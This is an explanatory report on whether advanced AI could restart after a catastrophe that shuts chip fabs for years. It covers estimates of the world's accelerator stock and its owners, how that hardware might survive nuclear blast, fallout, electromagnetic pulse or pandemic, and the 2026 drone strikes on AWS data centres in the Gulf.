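# Restarting advanced AI after a global catastrophe from surviving chips, model weights and published methods

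## Why might AI restart without new chip factories?

Developers train and run advanced artificial intelligence (AI) models on accelerators, chips designed for the arithmetic of AI, such as Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs). Very few places can make these chips. Most come from East Asia, where one Taiwanese company, TSMC, handles nearly all the most advanced manufacturing, according to the research group Epoch AI. A nuclear war, a severe pandemic or a war over Taiwan could close the chip factories, or fabs, for years.

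Closing the chip factories would not alone destroy the accelerators already in data centres, the models already copied to disks around the world, or the methods already published. This is the basis for the claim that, after a catastrophe that halts chipmaking for years, these resources would be enough to continue advanced AI before anyone could make new chips. The claim also holds that leadership in AI would pass from chipmakers to whoever has the surviving chips.

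### Chips, weights and methods

An accelerator can do tens to thousands of times as much AI arithmetic as a consumer processor, according to *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, on the website If Anyone Builds It. The paper gives the price of Nvidia's H100, a common accelerator in mid-2025, as about $30,000, and compares the power each chip draws to that of an average American home. One H100-equivalent (H100e) is computing capacity equal to the peak speed of one H100 at 8-bit arithmetic, which is fast, coarse and suited to AI. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* counts the leading developers' hardware in H100e.

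Making such a chip can take more than a thousand process steps and, for some circuits, as many as 500 specialised chemicals, according to OECD figures in *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026). A fab also needs service engineers, spare parts and continual adjustment. Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes the machines that print the finest patterns, and very few firms make the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) stacked beside each accelerator. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) says a fab usually takes three to five years to build. TSMC's chief executive, C. C. Wei, said two to three years in remarks quoted in Stratechery's newsletter article *TSMC Risk*. Both figures presumably depend on suppliers still operating. *If Anyone Builds It* estimates that even a technologically advanced country would need more than a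 decade to reproduce the whole supply chain.

AI models are easier to preserve than the chips they run on. A model is a network of simple calculating units joined by connections of varying strength. Training shows the network billions or trillions of examples and adjusts these strengths when the network makes mistakes. The resulting numbers are the model weights, which *Beyond the Binary* (2026) describes as capturing what the model has learned. The weights and a short program together make up the working model. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, while a closed model's weights stay with its developer.

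Running a finished model, called inference, needs much less hardware than training it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, pre-training, the first and most computationally demanding stage of training, takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of GPUs or TPUs. Survivors could therefore run a model that they could never have trained. The gap has narrowed somewhat because newer "reasoning" models work through a problem in many written steps, which takes more computation for each answer.

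Published methods would remain, along with chips and model weights. Algorithmic progress is improvement in methods that reduces the computation needed to reach a given level of capability. Effective compute is physical computation multiplied by this gain in efficiency, so a laboratory that lost half its chips but doubled the efficiency of its methods would have as much effective compute as before.

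AI might restart without new chip factories because closing the fabs would stop the flow of new accelerators without removing the installed stock, meaning those already in working service. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) relies on this distinction when it discusses a public reserve that would buy up new chips and release them slowly. Such a reserve would slow AI progress without reversing it, because it would not affect existing computing power, algorithms or data. Closing the fabs would be harsher, since the stock would stop growing and then shrink as chips failed. The lost growth would also be large. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock tripled in 2025, so if the fabs had stopped on the first day of that year, the world would have ended it with at most a third of the capacity it actually had.

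People can make a million copies of model weights or published methods from one surviving copy with very little effort. They can't make new accelerators from surviving ones, so until a chip factory reopens, the surviving accelerators are the whole supply, which shrinks each time one fails.

### The argument, premise by premise

Set out in order, the argument has five premises and a conclusion. Each depends on a question that evidence can at least partly answer.

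1. Chip production stops for years. This depends on how soon anyone could make new chips again.
2. A useful share of the installed stock survives. That share is the survival fraction. It depends on how much hardware exists, who holds it, and how much of it would come through a nuclear war or a pandemic.
3. The holders can keep the surviving chips running. The measure here is the attrition rate, the share of surviving accelerators lost each year to failure without replacement.
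4. Capable weights and sufficient know-how survive. The questions are which models would remain, what they would be worth, and whether the survivors would know how to build frontier AI, the frontier being the level of the most capable models at a given time.
5. Chips, weights and know-how together suffice for frontier work. This depends on what a surviving cluster could train, and on whether AI could keep improving with no new chips. (Modelling of strikes on computing capacity points to delays of a few years, though it lets some production continue or recover.)
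6. Therefore whoever holds these things leads. The test is whether leadership would really pass from the chipmakers to the holders.

The premises about hardware combine into a simple formula. If N₀ is the stock before the catastrophe, s the survival fraction and a the attrition rate, the stock after t years is

N(t) = N₀ × s × (1 − a)^t

Suppose, for illustration, that half the chips survive and a tenth of those still working fail each year. After five years, about 30 per cent of the original stock still works. If methods became three times as efficient in that time, effective compute would be nearly nine-tenths of its old level. Small changes in the assumptions change the result a lot, and the calculation leaves out electricity, networks and staff, without which working chips are useless.

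The first premise is in tension with the next two. An event severe enough to keep every fab in the world shut for years would probably also do some harm to data centres, power grids and engineers. The argument works only if the catastrophe disables fabs but leaves the rest mostly intact. This could happen, because a fab depends on many more suppliers than a data centre does, but it has to be shown separately for each kind of catastrophe.

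The premises also aren't enough to establish the conclusion. If the countries that make or design chips also hold most of the surviving ones, the lead doesn't pass to anyone new. A lead that depends on old hardware lasts only until someone else has a working chip factory.

### Three meanings of "resume"

To say that AI would "resume" can mean any of three things, and they differ greatly in difficulty.

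The easiest way to restart AI is to run existing models. This takes a copy of the weights, the program that runs them, enough accelerators to hold the model, and electricity.

Improving existing models is harder. Developers would start with surviving weights and train them further on selected material, have the model practice on problems with checkable answers, or build better software around it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes this later training as moderately compute-intensive and pre-training as highly compute-intensive. One method that needs relatively little compute is distillation, in which a "student" model learns from the outputs of a stronger "teacher". Some researchers have produced highly capable models this way from as few as 1,000 examples. But distillation needs an existing teacher, so it can spread capability among survivors but cannot directly raise the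 best level anyone has reached.

The hardest task is training models more capable than any that existed before the catastrophe. *If Anyone Builds It* puts a leading training run in 2025 at more than 100,000 chips. The lack of new chip factories would hinder this task most, because developers have long advanced the frontier partly by using more chips each time.

The line between improving a model and passing the old frontier is not always clear. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, recent gains have come increasingly from later training and from extra computation when models are used, rather than from larger models alone. Survivors who held one of the best models might therefore push it past the old frontier without repeating its pre-training. Those who held only a weaker open-weight model would first have to close the gap. Either way, a salvaged server that answers questions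 shows only that AI has restarted in the easiest sense. Leadership as meant in the claim requires at least the second sense and probably the third.

### Three kinds of catastrophe

The mildest case is the loss of the main fabs alone, most plausibly in a war over Taiwan that spares the rest of the world. Data centres outside the war zone keep their power and staff, and nearly all the chips there survive. Some new chips are still made. *Does the Taiwan invasion prevent mankind from obtaining the aligned ASI?*, a forum post that simulates American and Chinese computing capacity after such a war, assumes that fabs in the two countries would supply about a tenth or less of the former world market. Supply could be even lower at first, because only a portion of TSMC's advanced chips come from Arizona, and Stratechery notes that those must go back to Taiwan for packaging and testing.

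A large nuclear war could disrupt power, chipmaking and expertise at the same time. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) lists ways war could hold AI back: it can wreck power plants, grids and fuel supplies, destroy fabs or the specialist factories that supply them, some of which are the only ones of their kind, and kill, conscript or scatter experts. Nuclear weapons can also produce a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse (HEMP), a burst of energy from an explosion far above the ground that can damage electronics over a wide area. A commenter on the forum post *AI 2027 versus World War 2027* argues that if China and the United States destroyed each other's grids with pulse weapons, AI would fall far behind schedule in both countries. A restart without new fabs would then depend on places outside the war and how many accelerators they have.

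A severe pandemic would reduce the workforce without damaging hardware. No study traces this case through to AI hardware, so what follows is inference. A fab that depends on visiting engineers and constant adjustment would probably stop early, while the accelerators remained undamaged. The survival fraction would be nearly one on the day the fabs closed, but data centres and power stations would then run short of the technicians who repair them. A pandemic therefore casts doubt mainly on the third premise, whereas a nuclear war casts doubt mainly on the second.

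### Where the idea comes from

Pieces of the claim have circulated for years, mostly in online discussion. In an early exchange on LessWrong, a forum that often discusses the long-run future of AI, people debated how a nuclear war would affect future technology. One participant suggested that power would shift towards those who had stayed out of the war. Someone else replied that this deserved more thought, and wondered whether future technology would then be more likely to emerge in Australia than in the present great powers. In another comment, a participant called any estimate of the war's effect pointless without a very detailed model of how advanced AI would arrive, and asked whether such a war would even alter Moore's law, the long-running trend towards more transistors on each chip. The exchange dealt more with geography and natural resources than with hardware.

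The essay *Slowing Moore's Law* argues that if research went on but every chip factory were gone, the knowledge would be "sterile", because people could make chips only by hand and in small quantities. This is persuasive about knowledge of how to build better chips. However, survivors could apply knowledge of how to build better AI to the chips they already had, as far as that stock allowed.

In a 2022 discussion of a world without TSMC, a policy director from the American semiconductor industry's trade association described users left with only the chips they already owned, and cloud computing that had basically stopped growing. A reader then asked how much computing power chip factories add each year compared with everything made before. The reader reasoned that if computing power doubled every eighteen months, the factories would match the entire existing stock in that time, which seemed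 too extreme to believe. The doubt may have been fair for computing as a whole, but the stock of accelerators has since doubled in less than eighteen months. *No More GPUs*, also from 2022, predicted that AI developers in such a shortage would turn to older chips, smaller datasets and more efficient model designs.

A footnote in *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* comes closest to the full claim. It describes a scenario in which China disables the American fabs and the United States retaliates against the Chinese ones, until perhaps nobody is left making chips. The author guesses that America's "larger preexisting stock of compute might give it an advantage" in that case, but calls the post mostly speculation and asks people with more knowledge to model how a war would affect AI. No study appears to cover the whole claim, from the closing of the fabs to the change of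 leadership.

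## How much AI hardware exists, and who holds it?

By the end of 2025, companies had sold accelerators with a combined capacity of about 20 million H100e, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Some were not yet running because data centres need time to install them. About 16 million H100e were operating if installation takes three months, or about 12 million if it takes six. N₀ in the formula for surviving hardware would therefore have been between 12 and 16 million H100e at that date.

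The stock is much larger now, and growth rates give a rough idea of its size. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. The stock tripled to 20 million H100e in 2025, so buyers added roughly 13 million that year. At the same pace they would add about 33 million in 2026, for a total of about 53 million. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, reports that total capacity grows 2.6-fold a year, which implies about 52 million. Both rates come from Epoch AI's sales data, so the two results are not independent. Perhaps 10 million of those H100e would not yet be installed, leaving a little over 40 million in operation at the end of 2026.

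### How Epoch AI estimates the stock

Chip companies rarely publish how many accelerators they sell, so Epoch AI estimates the number from revenue. Nvidia, the largest seller, reports its AI computing revenue every quarter, and it totaled $102 billion in the fiscal year that ended in January 2025. Epoch AI splits this revenue among chip models, relying mostly on what Nvidia has told investors, and then divides each model's share by an estimated average price. It assumes that the H100 and the closely related H200 sold for an average of between $25,000 and $32,000 in 2024.

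Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that by October 2025 the company had shipped 4 million chips of the H100's generation and 3 million of the next, Blackwell, excluding sales to China. Epoch AI's model gives 4.3 million and about 2.5 million. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, count a Blackwell chip as about 2.5 H100e, so the model may undercount by a little under a million H100e overall, or around 5 per cent of the world total.

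Chip numbers for the other companies are harder to estimate. Google buys its TPUs through Broadcom, a chip designer that arranges their manufacture, so Epoch AI estimates what Google pays Broadcom and divides by a price per chip based on the cost of parts. It combines outside analysts' estimates for Huawei. It is least confident in its figures for Amazon, which depend on one company disclosure, the size of known data centres and a few analysts. Most of the error ranges in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* span a factor of about two. Some of these errors should cancel in the total.

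The H100e leaves out memory and the links between chips, which often limit how fast a model runs. Li found that the capacity to run AI agents, models that carry out long tasks, grew 4.6-fold in the year when arithmetic capacity grew 2.6-fold. The newest chips are therefore more useful for running models than their H100e rating suggests. The unit also doesn't show the number of physical devices. A million H100e could be a million H100s or 400,000 Blackwell chips, and each Blackwell failure would remove 2.5 times as much capacity as an H100 failure.

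### A young fleet

Rapid growth means that most of the stock is new. If capacity grows by a factor g each year and nobody retires any chips, the share of it that is less than x years old is

1 − g^(−x)

If the stock triples every year, half of the capacity is less than eight months old, two thirds is less than a year old, and eight ninths is less than two years old. At the slower growth rate of 2.6-fold a year, 62 per cent is less than a year old. Epoch AI does not subtract retired chips from its totals. Subtracting them would make the fleet only slightly younger, because old chips make up so little of the capacity.

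If the fabs closed today, survivors would therefore start with hardware that has most of its working life ahead of it, though the length of that life is disputed. This advantage depends on sales continuing to grow. If sales levelled off and chips lasted six years, only a sixth of the fleet would be less than a year old. Spending on AI hardware and data centres was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1 per cent of world output, and Epoch AI sees no guarantee that it will keep growing quickly. A catastrophe in the 2030s might well leave survivors with an older fleet.

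The date of the catastrophe also matters because the stock of hardware is growing so fast that one more year of purchases can outweigh the loss of half of it. The world had bought roughly 7 million H100e by the end of 2024, 20 million by the end of 2025, and probably more than 50 million by the end of 2026. If a catastrophe at the end of 2026 destroyed half of all accelerators, about 26 million H100e would remain, more than the whole world had a year earlier.

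The world's stock of AI hardware is growing, so a later catastrophe would leave survivors more chips and make any given model easier for them to run. The extra chips would do much less to help them surpass the best models from before the catastrophe, because the leading developers' hardware is growing at least as fast as the world's. OpenAI's computing power, for example, grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025.

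### Owners and users

Epoch AI estimates that the American companies Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity in the last quarter of 2025, up from 63 per cent at the start of 2024. Google alone held about 5 million H100e, roughly a quarter of the world total, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Meta held about 2.3 million. That leaves about a third of the world's capacity for Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle together.

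Many of the developers of leading models own few chips. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of theirs from cloud companies, as Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) explains. Google and Meta own most of what they use, but their AI laboratories have to share it with other parts of the business. About half of Google's AI computing goes to its cloud division, which rents much of it to outside customers, and Meta uses many of its accelerators to choose the posts and advertisements that people see. Epoch AI's estimates of what each developer had at the end of 2025 are less certain than its sales figures:

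| Developer | Capacity it could use | Whose chips |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | About 1.7 million H100e | Mostly rented |
| Anthropic | Probably 1 million H100e or more | Mostly rented, from Amazon and Google |
| xAI | 600,000 to 700,000 H100e | Mostly its own |
| Google DeepMind | Probably under 2 million H100e | Google's |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | Probably less than OpenAI | Mostly Meta's |

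Together these five probably used less than half of the world's operating capacity. The rest likely ran smaller developers' models, open-weight models, recommendation systems, and AI for images, biology and robotics. Much of this work could stop in an emergency, so survivors might be able to give frontier research more chips than it had before the catastrophe. This inference assumes that enough chips were in the same place and that someone had the authority to reassign them.

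The users of AI hardware change quickly. In the spring of 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis with about 300,000 H100e, from its competitor xAI. Use is also becoming more concentrated. OpenAI and Anthropic together probably used 15 to 20 per cent of the world's operating capacity at the end of 2025. In an illustration by Epoch AI, two companies start with a fifth of the world's capacity. If they quadruple their capacity every year while the world's triples, they reach about 80 per cent of the total within five years. They might still be renting that capacity, and a lease may not give them much control over the hardware after a catastrophe.

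### Which countries have the chips?

Factories in Taiwan package nearly all advanced AI chips, so customs records show fairly well where the chips go next. Bogaart and colleagues report that since 2022, 72 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China, including the chips China makes itself. The American share is rising, and reached 78 per cent of new capacity in the first half of 2026, according to a Taiwanese news report on the same data (何, 2026, *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*).

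A little under a fifth of the capacity is therefore in the rest of the world. That would be perhaps 7 to 9 million of the roughly 50 million H100e sold by the end of 2026, at least as much as the whole world had two years earlier. This stock would still be there if the United States and China destroyed each other's data centres. These shares are based on where the chips are, and American cloud companies own some of the machines in other countries.

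China's share is the least certain. 何 reports that it has about 18 per cent of the world's AI chips by number, but many are weaker models, partly because American export controls keep the best ones out. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a central estimate of 660,000 H100e smuggled into China by the end of 2025, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Court cases and press investigations document nearly 300,000 of these, equal to about a quarter of what China had bought legally or made itself. Its legal purchases and own production would then come to about 1.2 million H100e, and its total to between 1.5 and 2.8 million, or 7 to 14 per cent of the world's purchases.

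The upper half of that range looks plausible. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) estimates that the restricted Nvidia chips that ended up in China draw more than 1.5 gigawatts of power. OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100e in data centres with 1.9 gigawatts of capacity, and at that ratio 1.5 gigawatts would be about 1.3 million H100e. The comparison is rough, and some of the chips in China may have arrived after 2025. Chinese owners are secretive about their largest machines, and the Federal Reserve (2026) advises treating the data on Chinese clusters as lower bounds.

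Chinese companies use many chips outside China. The capacity they rent in foreign clouds equals about a million H100s in 2026 and could reach 2.8 million by the end of 2027, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), a Russian trade report that draws on the *South China Morning Post*. They would lose this capacity as soon as the network connection failed or the host country cut it off.

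### Large sites and small ones

The difference between the two countries is clearest at their largest data centres. Huawei's campus at Horinger in Inner Mongolia is probably one of the three largest AI sites in China. Cottier and Bye estimated its size from satellite images. They counted the cooling units, calculated how much heat these could remove and therefore how much power the computers could draw, and then estimated which Huawei chips were available to fill the racks. They estimated that the campus holds 113,000 chips, equivalent to about 81,000 H100e (90 per cent range 36,000 to 141,000). SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world, has roughly 1.1 million H100e, about 14 times as much.

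Horinger also uses more electricity for the same work. Its computers draw 170 megawatts, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026), or about 2.1 kilowatts per H100e. OpenAI's data centres drew about 1.1 kilowatts per H100e at the end of 2025. Survivors with little power to spare would get about half as much computing per megawatt at a site like Horinger as at one like OpenAI's.

There seems to be no published figure for the share of the world's stock in the largest few dozen sites, but the sites of known size allow a rough estimate. At the end of 2025, Amazon's Project Rainier campus in Indiana held about 500,000 H100e, and the two Colossus sites together held about 550,000. These three sites had between 6 and 7 per cent of the 16 million H100e in operation. Half of that stock would have filled 16 sites as large as Project Rainier, or about 100 as large as Horinger is now. Few sites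 can have been as large as Project Rainier, so half of the world's capacity was probably in 20 to 100 sites.

The other half was in smaller cloud data centres, company server rooms and research institutes. These would be harder to destroy all at once than the biggest sites, but they are much less useful for training, because chips that train a model together constantly exchange results over very fast links. A thousand small clusters joined by the ordinary internet cannot easily do the work of one large cluster.

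### Hardware outside the counts

Epoch AI leaves gaming GPUs out of its totals, although some people use them for AI. They far outnumber accelerators, but they could add only a limited amount of computing power. Gaming cards and everything else Nvidia sells outside data centres have brought in less than a fifth of its revenue since 2024. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory and an H200 has 141, while most gaming cards have well under 40, too little to hold a large model. People could spread a model over many cards, but home internet connections are thousands of times slower than the links inside an AI server. Survivors could use gaming GPUs to run small models, one to a machine, but would struggle to train anything large on them.

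The totals already include many university machines, because Epoch AI counts a chip when its maker sells it, whoever the buyer is. An H100 in a physics department is therefore in the 20 million even if no list of owners mentions the university. The totals omit chips sold before the data begin, which for Nvidia is 2022. Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* found that capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since then. Going back four years at that rate from 20 million H100e gives fewer than 200,000 at the end of 2021, less than 1 per cent of the later total. Many of those older chips have probably stopped working.

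Nobody seems to have measured unsold inventory either. It is probably small, because buyers have been competing for chips. The hourly price of renting a GPU rose by about 30 per cent in early 2026. Nearly finished chips are a larger reserve in principle, but most of them are in Taiwan's packaging plants, and a war over the island could destroy or trap them.

The largest reserve is chips that buyers have paid for but not yet switched on. At the end of 2025 these came to between 4 and 8 million H100e, or two to five times OpenAI's capacity. The share of chips waiting to be switched on may since have fallen, as CoreWeave, which rents out accelerators, took about three months to install new hardware in early 2025 but only weeks by the end of the year. Chips in a warehouse cannot run without racks, power, cooling and network cables, which may be scarce after a catastrophe, but technicians could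 still use the chips as spares for the same kind of server.

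## How much of the hardware would survive a nuclear war or a pandemic?

Catastrophes that would all close the chip fabs could leave very different numbers of accelerators intact. A nuclear explosion can destroy a data centre, and an electromagnetic pulse can damage electronics across much of a continent while leaving buildings standing. A pandemic would not physically damage chips. Here, a chip counts as surviving if it would still work given power, cooling and staff, even though these might take a long time to restore.

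The survival fraction, s, is an average over data centres, weighted by their size. If each site has a share w of the world's capacity and a probability p of coming through intact, the fraction to expect is

s = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + w₃p₃ + …

Concentrating chips in fewer sites doesn't change the average share of capacity that survives if the probabilities stay the same, but it makes the outcome more variable. Suppose 40 equal sites held all the world's capacity, each with an independent, even chance of surviving. About 19 times in 20, between a third and two thirds of the capacity would survive. Real data centres wouldn't be independent, because those in one country would go through the same war. Uncertainty about which countries fight and how far the war spreads therefore matters much more than luck at individual sites.

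### Blast, fire and fallout

A nuclear explosion on or near the ground sends out a wave of high pressure that crushes nearby buildings. The pressure drops quickly with distance, and a building more than a few tens of kilometres away would normally stay standing. Data centres are usually wide, low halls with their cooling equipment, transformers and backup generators on the roof or in a yard outside. At moderate distances, a blast could wreck this outdoor equipment but leave the servers indoors unharmed, so the chips would survive in a building that could no longer power or cool them.

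The flash of heat from a nuclear explosion can start many fires at once, and broken gas pipes and wiring start others. These fires can spread well beyond the area of heavy blast damage, especially if few firefighters can reach them. A data centre has few windows and little wood, but its batteries and cable insulation burn. Smoke alone can ruin electronics, because soot often carries acids and salts that corrode circuit boards.

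Fallout forms when an explosion close to the ground sucks up soil, which becomes radioactive and drifts downwind, sometimes for hundreds of kilometres. As a rule of thumb, its radiation falls tenfold for every sevenfold increase in the time since the explosion, so the level after one hour drops to about a tenth after seven hours, a hundredth after two days and a thousandth after two weeks. Ordinary commercial chips generally tolerate many times the radiation dose that would kill a person. Fallout could keep technicians out of a site for weeks, or longer in the worst places, but most of the hardware would still be there when they returned.

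The fraction of AI hardware that would survive a nuclear war depends mainly on how many data centres are close to places that the combatants attack. Companies build some data centres near large cities to respond quickly to customers, and others in remote areas where land and electricity are cheap. Developers can train a model far from any customer, so the big clusters that matter most for frontier work need not be near a city. This gives some reason to expect that a higher fraction of AI hardware would survive than of city buildings in general. The advantage would disappear if combatants regarded data centres as military assets in their own right, as Iran apparently did in 2026.

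### How an electromagnetic pulse reaches a computer

A high-altitude electromagnetic pulse (HEMP) comes from an explosion so high that its blast and heat do little at ground level. The pulse has three parts, which arrive in sequence and affect different equipment (Congressional Research Service, *Ensuring Electricity Infrastructure Resilience Against Deliberate Electromagnetic Threats*, 2022).

The fast part, which engineers call E1, most directly threatens servers. Radiation from the explosion knocks electrons off molecules in the upper air, and as these electrons move through the Earth's magnetic field they produce an intense burst of radio energy. The burst takes about 2.5 billionths of a second to build up and can reach 50,000 volts per metre at the worst-affected place on the ground, according to Power Magazine's *EMP Threat Real but Limited, EPRI Says in Much-Anticipated Report*. It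 can upset or burn out a circuit directly, or enter through any wire that acts as an antenna, including a power lead or a copper network cable a few metres long.

The intermediate part, E2, resembles lightning, though it covers a much wider area. Its field is only about 100 volts per metre. Many scientists think existing lightning protection would cope with it, according to the Congressional Research Service, but others warn that E1 might already have disabled that protection.

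The slow part of the electromagnetic pulse, E3, lasts from a second to several minutes. Hot, electrically charged debris from the explosion disturbs the Earth's magnetic field, which induces an electric field along the ground. This field is only tens of volts per kilometre, so only very long conductors pick up a high voltage. At 50 volts per kilometre, a 100-metre cable in a data centre would pick up about 5 volts, and a 300-kilometre power line about 15,000. The resulting current can overheat the grid's large transformers and make the grid's voltage collapse. E3 would rarely harm a chip directly, but a disrupted grid delivers uneven power that can damage customers' equipment.

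### How much damage would a pulse do?

In 2019 the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), which electricity companies fund, published the most influential study of the American grid. The three-year study, carried out with specialists from government departments and national laboratories, concentrated on protective relays, the electronic devices that disconnect faulty power lines. The researchers exposed relays to simulated pulses in a laboratory, injected surges into the attached cables, and recorded the levels at which the relays failed. They then compared these levels with the surges that a computer model predicted for relays across the grid.

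A nuclear explosion at high altitude produces an electromagnetic pulse that starts with a fast component, E1, and ends with a slow one, E3. A moderately powerful E1 would disrupt or damage about 5 per cent of the relays at the ends of transmission lines, and a more severe one about 15 per cent, according to EPRI Journal's *New EPRI Research Outlines Possible Impacts and How to Protect Against Them*. E3 could black out several states, but the researchers didn't expect it to destroy many large transformers at once. EPRI concluded that its results did not support the common fear of a nationwide blackout lasting many months or years, and it expected power to return about as quickly as after other large outages.

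According to Power Magazine, that last forecast applies only if utilities have already protected their equipment against E1. American law doesn't require them to. The Congressional Research Service cites observers who describe private investment in such protection as uneven and limited. Of the 11 electricity suppliers that replied to questions from government auditors, only 3 had studied how a pulse might affect their networks.

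Specialists in electromagnetic defence from the armed forces, government and industry published a long rebuttal within months. They objected that EPRI had modelled only one explosion and had assumed weaker pulses than an attacker could produce. EPRI's peak strength for E3 was less than half the level that a commission set up by Congress had derived from Soviet test data. The commission had also found that relays malfunctioned or broke at surges of 3,000 to 5,000 volts, whereas those in EPRI's laboratory withstood at least 15,000. The critics also thought EPRI had underestimated how one failure on a grid leads to others. In 2003, overgrown trees touching power lines started a blackout that cut off some 50 million people in North America. A pulse could make relays fail in thousands of places at once.

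Their most damaging objection is that EPRI studied the transmission grid but left out power stations, local distribution and everything that customers plug in. EPRI accepts this. Randy Horton, who led the research, said a pulse "would hit everything" and that nobody should think EPRI had solved the problem. The study is good evidence that most large transformers would survive a pulse of the strength it modelled, but it is much weaker evidence that power would soon return, and it provides no evidence about servers.

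Both sides also have interests at stake. Utilities would have to pay for any protection the government required, and one critic suggested that EPRI had concentrated on the equipment for which utilities could most easily recover the cost. Many of the critics have spent their careers on defence against pulses. Experiments can't easily settle the dispute, because a 1963 treaty banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere and in space. An American test in 1962 put out 36 strings of streetlights in Hawaii, about 900 miles away, and set off burglar alarms. Soviet tests reportedly damaged power supplies and communications, but none of the affected places had anything like a modern data centre.

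Researchers have since exposed computers on the ground to electromagnetic pulses. *Effects of Electromagnetic Energy on Electronics* (Lyke, 2022) lists desktop computers, servers, routers and network switches among the equipment tested, but gives no failure rates and does not mention accelerators. Uptime Institute's *Electromagnetic pulse and its threat to data centers* warns that a pulse can permanently damage equipment. None of this evidence covers modern accelerators in their racks, so any failure rate for them is a guess.

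A data centre's construction might partly protect its hardware from a pulse. Steel racks and server cases block part of the field, although some gets through gaps and cable openings. Optical fibre, which carries many of the longer connections in an AI cluster, doesn't pick up currents as copper does. Battery systems that smooth the incoming power might absorb a surge before it reached the servers, though they would be damaged themselves. But accelerators are vulnerable because they work at around one volt, and E1 could enter through the copper cables inside and between racks. Even if the chips survived, a pulse might burn out the cooling system's controls, which would shut down the site.

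Chips that buyers have yet to install, equivalent to millions of H100s, would probably survive an electromagnetic pulse better than chips in use, because they have no long cables attached. One explosion can expose about three million square miles to E1, the fastest part of the pulse. That is roughly the area of the United States without Alaska and Hawaii. E1 weakens towards the edges of this area and cannot pass beyond the horizon, so accelerators on other continents would be unaffected unless there were further explosions there.

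### The drone strikes on Amazon's data centres

The best real-world evidence on how data centres withstand a war comes from the Persian Gulf. A few days after the United States and Israel began attacking Iran in early 2026, Iranian drones damaged three data centres belonging to Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), two in the United Arab Emirates and one in Bahrain.

AWS designs its network to survive the loss of a building. It divides each region into at least three zones, each with one or more data centres. The zones are far enough apart to escape the same local accident, but all within 100 kilometres of one another (Chan, 2026, *Iran's revenge*). If one data centre fails, others can usually take over its work. The sites also have backup power and water, but their fences, guards and cameras are meant to keep out intruders and cannot stop a drone.

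On 1 March, objects struck an AWS data centre in the Emirates and started a fire. Firefighters cut off both the mains supply and the backup generators while they fought it, according to AWS's account in 404 Media's *Amazon Data Centers on Fire After Iranian Missile Strikes on Dubai*. Drones directly hit a second site in the Emirates, and a drone that came down close to a data centre in Bahrain damaged it. AWS reported structural damage, loss of power and, at some of the sites, water damage from the firefighting.

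Staff at one site found major structural damage and 3 to 4 centimetres of water on the floor, according to an internal Amazon document cited in JBizNews' *Amazon says 3 data centers were damaged by drone strikes*. The damage took 19 racks of equipment offline, 14 of which ran AWS's main service for renting out computers. A large data centre can hold many hundreds of racks. If this early count was anywhere near complete, the strike itself disabled only a small part of the equipment, and the loss of power, the water and the danger to staff caused most of the harm.

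At first, the undamaged zones in Bahrain ran normally, as did one of the three zones in the Emirates, apart from some services that relied on the damaged zones. According to the notices collected in Sentivel's *Is Amazon Web Services down?*, AWS first expected the repairs in Bahrain to take "many hours", and then at least a day. In April a second Bahrain zone failed and the whole region became unavailable. Tom's Hardware's *Amazon's Middle East data centers damaged by Iran drone and missile attacks* reports that Iran had struck the sites several times. By 30 April AWS expected recovery in both countries to take several more months and had stopped billing customers there. Khaleej Times' *Amazon says damaged UAE cloud region recovery to take several months* (2026) reported that 37 services in the Emirates were still disrupted.

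In mid-September AWS said it could not restore anything held only in Bahrain, or only in one of the three zones in the Emirates. InfoQ's *AWS Cannot Restore Data Held Only in Damaged Middle East Availability Zones* (2026) reports that the damage in Bahrain affected several zones and exceeded what the system was designed to withstand. Geo News' *Amazon says unable to reactivate UAE, Bahrain data centres* (2026) says the Bahrain sites and one in the Emirates cannot be restarted. AWS continued work on the other two zones in the Emirates, including the one that had run normally in early March. It was replacing the damaged equipment in the Emirates and promised its next report on Bahrain for early 2027.

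Within two months of the first strike, at least four of the six zones in the two countries had suffered serious disruption. The number of disrupted zones is a poor guide to how much hardware was destroyed, because a zone can contain several buildings, and a server that AWS could not reach or restart may still have had working chips inside. In its notices, AWS gives no number of destroyed servers and does not separate accelerators from ordinary machines, so the strikes can't be used to estimate what fraction of hardware would survive. They do show that a few small weapons can put far more computing out of use than they physically destroy, and that early estimates of repair time can be wrong by a factor of hundreds.

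The case probably makes survival look too easy in some ways. The drones carried conventional explosives, so there was no widespread fire, fallout or electromagnetic pulse. They damaged only a small part of a worldwide company, which could send staff and spare parts from elsewhere. Most customers moved their work to AWS data centres in other countries. After a nuclear war, there might be no unaffected region to help.

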